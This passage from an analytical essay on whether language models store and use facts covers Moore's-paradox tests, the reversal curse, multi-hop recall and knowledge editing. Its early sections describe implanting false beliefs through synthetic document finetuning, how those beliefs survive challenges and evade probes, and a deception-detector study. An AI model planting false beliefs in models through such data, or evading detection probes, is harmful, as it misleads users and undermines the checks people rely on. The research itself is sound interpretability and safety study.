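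- *Generality*: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks.
- *Robustness*: whether the belief survives scrutiny and challenge.
- *Internal representation*: whether the network's activity for the implanted claim resembles its activity for true statements.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods. In the first, they wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME that also changes weights directly. The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which a language model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

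The researchers tested all three methods with the same challenges. In one, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact. In a third, another language model argued against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. The persuasive instructions worked well in ordinary questions and tasks, but the model often gave up the false claim when challenged. After SDF, it mostly kept the claim and sometimes argued that the challenger should accept it, citing details from the invented documents. The belief also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Switching languages changes the wording much more than any paraphrase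 in ParaRel does.

Results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. The table gives an example of each kind. Its last column shows whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could distinguish the SDF facts from true statements. For this test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller Llama model.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
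|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, it missed all of them |
| Recent event within the training period | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | It missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

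The gravity example shows how uneven an implanted belief can be. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. A claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada would probably be similarly fragile, because it contradicts so much of the model's training data. This resistance to the false claim is some evidence that other associations support the model's link between Canada and Ottawa, but the link could also simply be very strong. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer accounted for around 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most tests.

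### What resistance to challenge shows

Keeping an answer under pressure is a sign of knowledge only if the model would give it up for a good reason. Someone who believes that cakes should be baked at 450°F ought to reconsider on learning that they burn at that temperature. Slocum and colleagues gave this belief, among others, to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and told it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own firm beliefs.

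In another experiment, every training document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognized such documents as false. Yet training on them implanted every kind of fact except the obvious falsehoods about as well as training without the notice. A person who read 40,000 articles with this notice would have no reason to believe them. The resulting beliefs may be stable, but the model did not acquire them by weighing evidence, and a reliabilist would count that against them even if one happened to be true.

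A model might also be role-playing a belief it doesn't hold. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its reasoning, whereas the SDF models kept answering as if the fact were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) nevertheless argues that worries about role-play and sensitivity to context apply to implanted beliefs as much as to any others. Checking whether SDF has worked requires the same methods as checking whether an unmodified model believes something, so implanting a fact doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what counts as belief.

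Later experiments with SDF have had mixed results. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude on directly related questions but not its behaviour in other tasks. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to adopt whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. They stuck to these facts more firmly than a model with ordinary instructions, but still gave them up when challenged over several turns.

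### Whether stated beliefs match choices

Checking whether a model's different kinds of answer agree is a broader test than repeating a question. If a model gives an event a 60% chance, it should usually accept a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, because the average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all of its responses to the same case.

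The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the model answered three prompts about how likely the event was and 13 prompts that required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

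Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision depends on the degree of belief z as follows:

logit P(the model acts) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The prompt determines α and β, which stay the same for every case. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, this happens when the belief z is one third. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

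For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities predicted their choices less well.

The researchers also presented equivalent decisions in three ways. For instance, they told a model to act if the probability was above one third, or that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take the two-to-one bet described above. A model that maximizes the average outcome should act at the same degree of belief each time. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was a bet. This could reflect caution about losing points, like risk aversion in people, but their choices still depended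 on the description. The strongest models mostly did not show such effects. Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds for three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions more closely than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B.

This is good evidence that more capable models are more coherent, but it does not directly concern stored facts. The models had to judge uncertain events, mostly from information in the prompt, and a model could make very coherent choices based on a false belief. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. To test stored facts in the same way, researchers might ask a model how likely it is that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, where to send a letter to the Canadian government, and whether to bet that Toronto is the capital.

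Even a coherent model may not have one fixed belief. In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case several times, and the researchers asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This is reasonable for an uncertain diagnosis, since people also change their minds as they think. It would be more worrying if a model's answer about Canada's capital depended so much on its reasoning.

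### Saying one thing and accepting another

A stranger kind of conflict appears in sentences such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since anyone can be ignorant of a fact, but nobody can sensibly say them together. This is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that stating something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief.

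Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on 200 such sentences. Like people, the models generally rated them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than plain contradictions, and rewording made little difference. The models accepted the sentences much more often if the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

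The models were less consistent when they had to take both sides of a conversation. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When the experimenters asked what Robin might say, most of the models ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is" and expected her to say that it was not safe. But when asked what state of mind could explain the paradoxical sentence, the same models accepted Robin's state of mind. When they reasoned before answering, the models accepted 27–58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family, compared with 2–34% when they did not reason first.

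The two tasks are not exact opposites, because once someone has said something very odd, a listener has to imagine some explanation, even an unlikely one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox rather than work out what a speaker could mean. Models from the Qwen family and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their reasoning texts, which supports this. For stored facts, the result is a warning that a model can give stable, correct verdicts on a topic without connecting them to its other answers. It also shows that more reasoning does not always make answers more consistent with each other.

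### Facts that a model stores but does not express

When a model answers inconsistently, either it doesn't know the fact, and its correct answers were lucky or depended on a familiar phrase, or it knows the fact but sometimes fails to retrieve it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models sometimes fail to retrieve facts they know.

They measure knowledge by comparing every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one:

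K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Suppose the candidates are Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Calgary. If a model gives Toronto the highest probability and Ottawa the second highest, Ottawa ranks above three of the four wrong answers, so K is 0.75. K depends on where the scores come from. "External" scores use only the probabilities of the model's outputs, while "internal" scores may use the network's hidden activity. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if internal scores give a higher K than any external ones.

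The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. For the internal score, they used a probe trained on other questions to recognize correct answers. The external scores were the probability of each answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

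K was 40% higher on average with the internal scores, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one.

The probe did better even when the model only had to judge whether an answer was correct, so the fact that recognition is usually easier than recall cannot fully explain the result. It is harder to tell whether the probe measures the model's knowledge or its own. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions to identify correct answers from the network's internal activity, so it may use information in a way that the model never does. Also, when the model had not produced the right answer, that answer was the only candidate it had not written, and the probe may have picked it out for that reason. A useful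 control would be to add wrong answers that the model never wrote either and check whether the probe still ranks the right one highest.

Slocum and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified a false claim as true when the model got it from persuasive instructions. But the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. A probe can therefore detect what a model currently treats as true without showing whether the model will continue to do so.

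SDF also offers an example of failed retrieval. In standard SDF, each document starts with a special marker, which makes the model less likely to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that, in early experiments, models trained this way stated a new belief when asked directly but often did not apply it in other tasks. To make the belief more available, the researchers removed the marker and the ordinary web text from the training. They explain that training with the marker partly suppresses the facts when the prompt lacks it. If so, the models had stored the information, and the context determined whether they used it.

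### Human slips

Elazar and colleagues say that people rarely contradict themselves as BERT does, whereas Smolin and Wilder say that people show all the inconsistencies found in language models. These claims are about different kinds of inconsistency. People often give probabilities that don't match their bets, but few would name different cities if asked for Canada's "capital" and then its "seat of government".

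When someone who knows Canada's capital says "Toronto" by mistake, her other behaviour usually shows that it was a slip. She corrects herself when asked to repeat the answer, even if nobody tells her what was wrong. She also recognizes "Ottawa" at once and would not have booked a flight to Toronto to visit the parliament. Someone who doesn't know the capital might also change her answer, but she would be about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

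Some failures fit neither explanation. If a model stores a separate link for each wording, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, it could fail on one wording because the link for that wording is missing, not because something blocked its retrieval.

### Results that would separate the explanations

The table lists experiments that could help determine why a model sometimes answers "Toronto". Each would have to cover many countries, because a result for Canada alone might be a coincidence.

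| Experiment | Expected if the model lacks the fact | Expected if retrieval fails |
|---|---|---|
| Offer both cities in many wordings | The choice varies with the wording | The model nearly always chooses Ottawa |
| Ask it to check its answer, without a hint | Right and wrong answers change about equally often | Wrong answers become right far more often than the reverse |
| Apply a probe trained on other facts while the model answers "Toronto" | Ottawa scores no higher than its rivals | Ottawa scores highest |
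| Strengthen the internal signal that the probe detects | The right capital gains no more than other cities | The model names the right capital |

Asking a model to check its answer is the easiest test to run, because it needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong and 100 right answers, then corrects 70 of the wrong ones when asked to check and changes five of the right ones to wrong. This would suggest that the model had the information and missed it the first time. If it changed 40 answers in each group, it would probably be treating the request as a sign that it had made a mistake. The experimenter must word the request identically for right and wrong answers and should not let the model search the web.

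The main doubt about Gekhman and colleagues' probe is whether the information it detects is also available to the network. If strengthening the internal signal makes the model produce the right answer, that would show it is. Zhou and colleagues' work on negation is an encouraging precedent. When they weakened some later attention layers, the model gave correct answers that it had been suppressing.

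Even a successful intervention would not settle whether the model "knows" the fact. If a woman's memory contained the name "Ottawa" but she could never recall it, recognize it or act on it, few people would say that she knew the capital of Canada. The facts that models never produced in 1,000 attempts in Gekhman and colleagues' study are close to this case. It is much more natural to say that a model knows the capital if it answers "Ottawa" to most ordinary wordings of the question and corrects an occasional "Toronto" when it checks its answer.

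## Whether the fact is used in inference

A model could answer "Ottawa" to every wording of the question about Canada's capital and still be unable to do anything else with the fact. For example, it might fail to work out which city to visit to watch a debate in the Canadian parliament. People who know the capital can use that fact in ways nobody taught them, so an association that only produces the name would be a poor candidate for knowledge.

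### Beliefs and lower-level states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used this flexibility as one way to distinguish beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. For instance, native speakers can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, but they can't explain how. Stich supposed, for the sake of argument, that a mechanism in their minds stores and applies the rules of grammar.

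Suppose r is one of these rules, and a linguist comes to believe that if r is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes r, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If r is stored only in her language mechanism, she will not draw this conclusion, and r will influence almost nothing except her judgements about language.

Beliefs, by contrast, are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other. People can also acquire the same belief in many ways, such as from a friend, an instrument or a calculation. Stich's criterion concerns how wide a range of inferences a belief can contribute to, and does not require anyone to draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe.

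Stich also held that people can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them. Experiments on language models cannot easily test for consciousness, but they can test how widely a model uses a fact. If the association behind "Ottawa" does nothing except make that word likely after phrases about Canada's capital, it resembles the linguist's stored rule. Stich would still allow that the association represents the fact to some degree, because on his account a state represents a fact if it sufficiently resembles the belief in that fact, for example in its causes and effects.

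### Facts learned in one order

One of the simplest inferences is to reverse a fact. Someone who learns that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can say which country has Ottawa as its capital. Edited models are a poor test of this, and ordinary models have usually been trained on the fact in both orders. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided these problems in *The Reversal Curse* by training models on invented facts stated in a fixed order.

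The researchers invented people with unique descriptions. For 30 of them, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order. They then trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and asked questions in both directions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

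| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model with a weak link in the reverse direction might fail to produce the right name but still give it a higher probability than other names. To check this, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name after the description with that of a random name from the training text. In one run of the largest model, the right name scored −10.47 and the random name −10.28. They found no significant difference in any of 12 such comparisons across four model sizes, so the models had not formed even a weak link.

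Other training settings, another family of models and a larger set of 40,000 documents made no difference. But the models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. After three worked examples, GPT-3 did this with 100% accuracy in nearly every test, even in a version with only 350 million parameters. So the models could draw the inference from a sentence in the prompt but not from one they had only been trained on.

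The likely reason is that training only improves predictions of later tokens from earlier ones. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name trains the model to predict her work from her name, but not her name from her work. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this may add information about the work to the model's representation of Barrington without adding anything about Barrington to its representation of the work. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions. After training on facts in one direction, the part of the weight matrix needed for the reverse direction remains zero, so the model gives the right answer the same score as any wrong one.

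Different training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the failure to networks representing the same concept inconsistently and mixing up different concepts. Its redesigned networks overcame the failure, but one design relied on every name referring to a different concept, which would hinder learning if two names referred to the same one.

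A supporter of stored facts could compare a model with a telephone directory, which contains the owner of every number but is arranged by name, so finding a number's owner takes a long search. Similarly, one could find the director of "A Journey Through Time" by asking the model about each invented person in turn. The comparison explains how the model could store the fact and still fail the reverse question. But it also implies that the association helps only with inferences that start from the name. By Stich's criterion, the association falls between a belief and a stored rule of grammar.

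A model can fail to reverse a sentence without failing at inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement may not give a valid reversal. For example, "Ottawa is a city in Canada" doesn't make Ottawa the only correct answer to "Which city is in Canada?" The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each applies to only one person.

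Results for real people are harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them in 79% of cases. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, GPT-4 gave the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy might have affected the answers, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. The selection of pairs also favoured the celebrity-to-parent direction, since it included only parents that GPT-4 had already named.

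### Memorized text that cannot answer questions

The order of a sentence is one of the things that affect whether a model can use what it has learned. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

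When the training text contained one biography per person, with the details always in the same order, the model memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When it contained five per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to predict each detail from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on single biographies, their classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked "Meta Platforms" to the combination of Anya's birth date, university and other details rather than to Anya. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly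 all six details as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

This is one of the clearest examples of a strong association that does not amount to a stored fact about its subject. Given the rest of the biography, the model would almost certainly predict Anya's employer, and a cloze test with that prompt would count the prediction as knowledge. But the model could not answer if asked where Anya works.

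A fact as common as the one about Ottawa is unlikely to have this problem. Rare facts are more vulnerable, but training on other facts can help. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about the others. It seems to have learned a general way of storing details with a person's name.

### One more step

A model that can state a fact when asked may still be unable to draw a simple inference from it. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could already give nearly everyone's birth date and major and trained them on questions that required one more step, such as whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. They also gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked whether one person's major was luckier than another's.

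In one version of the training, the model had to answer directly. In another, it sometimes wrote the stored fact first, such as the month or the two majors. The training questions covered 50,000 people, and the table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on questions about other people.

| Question | Baseline | Direct answer | Stored fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the person born in an even-numbered month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
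| Which of two people was born in a later month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference in luckiness? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The models could recall the majors, and they could learn the luckiness scores, since they answered almost perfectly after writing the majors down. But they could not recall two majors and compare them without writing anything. Practice with written facts raised the accuracy of their direct answers about the luckier major only to 55.0%.

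Learning was very inefficient even for months, where there are only 12 to sort into odd and even. Models trained on questions about 10,000 people were still wrong about a quarter of the time when they answered directly.

Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave the birth dates of the celebrities in their test with 99% accuracy, but when asked to compare the birth dates of those born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. For those born between 1900 and 1950, it was right 71.1% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference, but dates within a single decade are also closer together and therefore harder to compare.

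GPT-4 could, however, tell whether two small numbers in the prompt had an even sum without writing the sum down. So the difficulty seems to be in using facts from the weights, as in the reversal experiments, rather than in taking unwritten steps in general.

### Joining two stored facts

Some inferences need two stored facts. To answer "Which canal runs through Canada's capital?", a model could get from Canada to Ottawa and then from Ottawa to the Rideau Canal. This is a better test of whether the model uses the fact that Ottawa is the capital than "Which province is Canada's capital in?" A model that took Toronto for the capital would still answer "Ontario" correctly, but the Rideau Canal doesn't run through Toronto. Even so, the model might answer the canal question through a direct link from "Canada", "capital" and "canal" to "Rideau".

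In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found that models often identify the linking entity, here Ottawa, in earlier layers and look up the second fact in later ones. If "Ottawa" emerges too late, the remaining layers may be unable to find the canal. The researchers therefore copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and resumed the computation from there. For some models, this could correct more than half of the wrong answers. That figure is generous, because they counted a question as corrected if any of the copies they tried worked. Still, the result suggests that a model can store both facts and fail only because it retrieves them in the wrong layers.

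Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas and contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the corresponding activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model must therefore have used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a single answer can depend on both an inference and a shortcut.

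*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a larger set of such questions. One question requires a model to identify General Motors as the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice and then name the company's chairperson. The researchers excluded questions when a model could not recall both facts separately. The knowledge neurons for each fact were 8–13% less active when the model had to combine the facts than when it answered a direct question about either one.

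Strengthening the neurons for both facts corrected 31–38% of the wrong answers. The researchers concluded that failures to retrieve facts cause more than a third of reasoning errors. That estimate is too high for at least one model, Llama 2, because strengthening the same number of random neurons also corrected 18% of its errors. In the other two models, strengthening random neurons corrected less than 3%.

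Another problem is that the neurons for the second fact directly promote the final answer, so strengthening them might make the chairperson's name more likely even if the model never identified General Motors. Strengthening only the neurons for the first fact is a better test of the inference, and this corrected 18–21% of the errors. In Llama 2, strengthening random neurons corrected almost as many, but for the other models the result is good evidence that they had stored a fact and failed to use it.

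The researchers also classified 28–44% of the correct answers as shortcuts because the neurons for at least one of the facts were not active enough. This assumes that a fact has the same neurons in every context, which is doubtful because Chen and colleagues found that different wordings often depend on different neurons. Some of these "shortcuts" may have been real inferences that used other neurons.

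Better ways of representing facts may make such inferences easier. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* reports that networks able to reverse facts could also chain together facts stored in their weights. On large arithmetic problems, they did better than leading language models that had the information available outside their weights. These networks were designed for the purpose, so the result shows that such inference is possible, but not that ordinary models do it.

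### Facts that a model sets aside

A model can also store the right information and be able to report it, but still base its answer on something else. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked for each river's length separately, so they could compare a model's choice with both the truth and the model's own figures. The questions covered ten subjects, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities.

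The models would have done consistently better if they had chosen according to their own figures. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had more accurate figures than some much larger models but made worse choices, so their errors did not come from a lack of information.

Three shortcuts influenced the choices: which item the question mentioned first, which was better known, and which had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest". These shortcuts often give the right answer. A model that ranks Toronto above Ottawa in population may have compared their populations or just chosen the more famous city. Lehmann and colleagues therefore also analysed a balanced set of questions in which each shortcut was right half the time and independent of the others. Order had the largest effect. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position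 the model chose more often.

Larger models relied more on their figures, particularly when the two values were far apart and the figures were accurate. This makes it more sensible that they used shortcuts in other cases, since a rough guess at a river's length is little help in comparing two rivers of similar length. People also use shortcuts, such as guessing that the more famous of two cities is larger. But someone who knows both populations would not normally ignore them because of the order of the cities in the question, and the smaller models often did something like this.

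### What written reasoning shows

Many of these failures become rarer when models write out their reasoning before answering. After writing out the two majors, Allen-Zhu and Li's model could compare them almost perfectly. This improvement may suggest, but does not prove, that the facts were available all along.

The majors were available in one sense, because they weren't in the prompt and the model had to get them from its weights. But writing a fact down changes the task. Once the model has written "Ottawa", the word is part of the text it is processing, and models were already good at reasoning from facts in the prompt. The stored association only has to produce the word, which is what the cloze test measures.

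Someone who thinks models know facts could reply that people also need to bring a fact to mind before they can reason with it. Stich's criterion doesn't require inference to be immediate or silent. If a model faces a question about canals and, without a hint, writes that the capital of Canada is Ottawa and that the Rideau Canal runs through Ottawa, it has selected two relevant facts and combined them, which a timetable cannot do. It would be unreasonable to ignore this ability just because the model writes out part of the process.

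This reply is convincing if the written facts lead to the answer, but they may not. When Lehmann and colleagues let Qwen models reason before choosing, accuracy rose by only 5–9 percentage points, and the choices still often disagreed with the figures the models gave separately. In many of the reasoning texts they examined, the model seemed to have decided first and then produced numbers to support its choice. An experimenter could test whether a written fact matters by changing "Ottawa" to "Toronto" partway through the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

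Writing out intermediate steps also doesn't help a model retrieve a fact if it can't recall those steps from the question. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* correctly in 65.9% of cases but the previous sentence in only 0.8%. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for the new number. This works because Bible verses, unlike the sentences of most novels, are numbered, and people write the numbers both before and after the text. The model can therefore recall the number from the text and the text from the number.

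### Whether a change spreads to related facts

Another way to test whether a fact is connected to others is to change it and see what else changes. Cohen and colleagues did this with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). For example, if an edit gives Johnny Depp a son called Jack, the model should also name Jack as the brother of Depp's daughter. Editing methods that changed the model's weights often failed to produce such consequences, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

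Zhong and colleagues found a similar contrast in *MQuAKE* (2023), a test in which the edited fact is one step in a longer chain of inference. After an edit that changes the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer when asked who the prime minister is married to. The edited models usually gave the new fact when asked directly but did very poorly on questions that depended on it.

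The editing methods may have caused these results, as with Niu and colleagues' tests, so the results are weak evidence about facts a model learned in the ordinary way. An edit that made Toronto the capital of Canada would also have clearer consequences than one that made Rome the capital, since Toronto's location and landmarks would stay the same.

Training on many documents can do better, as Slocum and colleagues showed by implanting a law of gravity in a model. The biographies suggest it helped that the documents presented the same claim in many different ways. A fact in the weights can therefore influence inferences well beyond the original sentence, although the model used the law too unevenly to meet Stich's criterion.

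### One-directional recall in people

The most natural defence of models against the reversal results is that people have the same weakness. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and few could give the line before a given line of a song they know well. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments that confirm the difference, including one that suggests people use a different process for recall in each direction, and research in which primates often failed to reverse an order they had learned.

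But this comparison does not clearly favour the view that models know facts. People have most trouble with reversal when they have learned a sequence by heart, and reciting a sequence is close to what critics think language models do. Someone who can say "Q" only by starting from "A" has memorized the alphabet but has little access to its individual letters. GPT-4's failure to find earlier sentences in a novel is a similar limitation, and is no reason to deny that it knows facts about the story.

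People sometimes fail to reverse a fact. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother might not recognize the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer on its own, but would probably agree at once if someone suggested that she was his mother. The fact would also help them choose between Cruise and another actor when asked who her son is. GPT-3, however, gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, and Berglund and colleagues say they know of no effect this stark in humans.

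A fairer test would give the model the same help by asking, "Is Daphne Barrington or Uriah Hawthorne the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" This question mentions the names before the description, so a model that had learned about Barrington with her name first might answer it correctly. If it did, its earlier failure would be more like a person's failure to think of a name. If it still chose at random, the comparison with human memory would be much less plausible.

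People's beliefs are also less well connected than Stich's examples may suggest. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states people express in words only imperfectly meet standards such as inferential integration. This is a good reason not to require perfect integration from models. But a person can usually combine a simple fact with new information on almost any subject, and we can reasonably ask how close a model comes to that.

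### Tests with arbitrary consequences

Stich's example of the linguist suggests a test. Her belief about Chomsky was unrelated to the process that stored the grammatical rule, so only a widely usable belief in the rule could combine with it. An experimenter could similarly give a model an arbitrary instruction, such as "If Canada's capital is farther north than Toronto, answer 'blue'; otherwise answer 'red'." No text would have linked Canada's capital with "blue" in this way, and reversing the colours in half of the prompts would rule out a preference for either word.

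The test would need many different instructions, including some about distance, history, travel and spelling, because success with a single type might reflect a narrow skill. It would also need many facts, preferably invented ones that appear in the model's original training in varied wordings. For each fact, the experimenter could compare direct answers when the fact is only in the weights with direct answers when it is also in the prompt:

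usefulness = (accuracy from the weights − accuracy without the fact) ÷ (accuracy from the prompt − accuracy without the fact)

A score of 1 would mean that the stored fact is as useful as the stated one, and 0 would mean that it is no use. Allen-Zhu and Li's results allow a rough comparison if we treat their baseline as the accuracy without the fact, and a fact the model writes out before answering as equivalent to one in the prompt. The score is then about 0.92 for judging whether a month is odd or even, but only 0.07 for picking the luckier major. A model that scored high on some tasks and low on most others would have something closer to Stich's stored rule than to a belief.

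Repeating the test and letting the model write out its reasoning would show whether it can then find the fact on its own. The experimenter would then have to change the written fact, or replace its internal representation as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas, to confirm that the answer depends on it. If changing "Ottawa" to "Toronto" made the answers to many unrelated instructions change to fit Toronto, it would be hard to maintain that the association was only a habit of completing sentences about Canada's capital.
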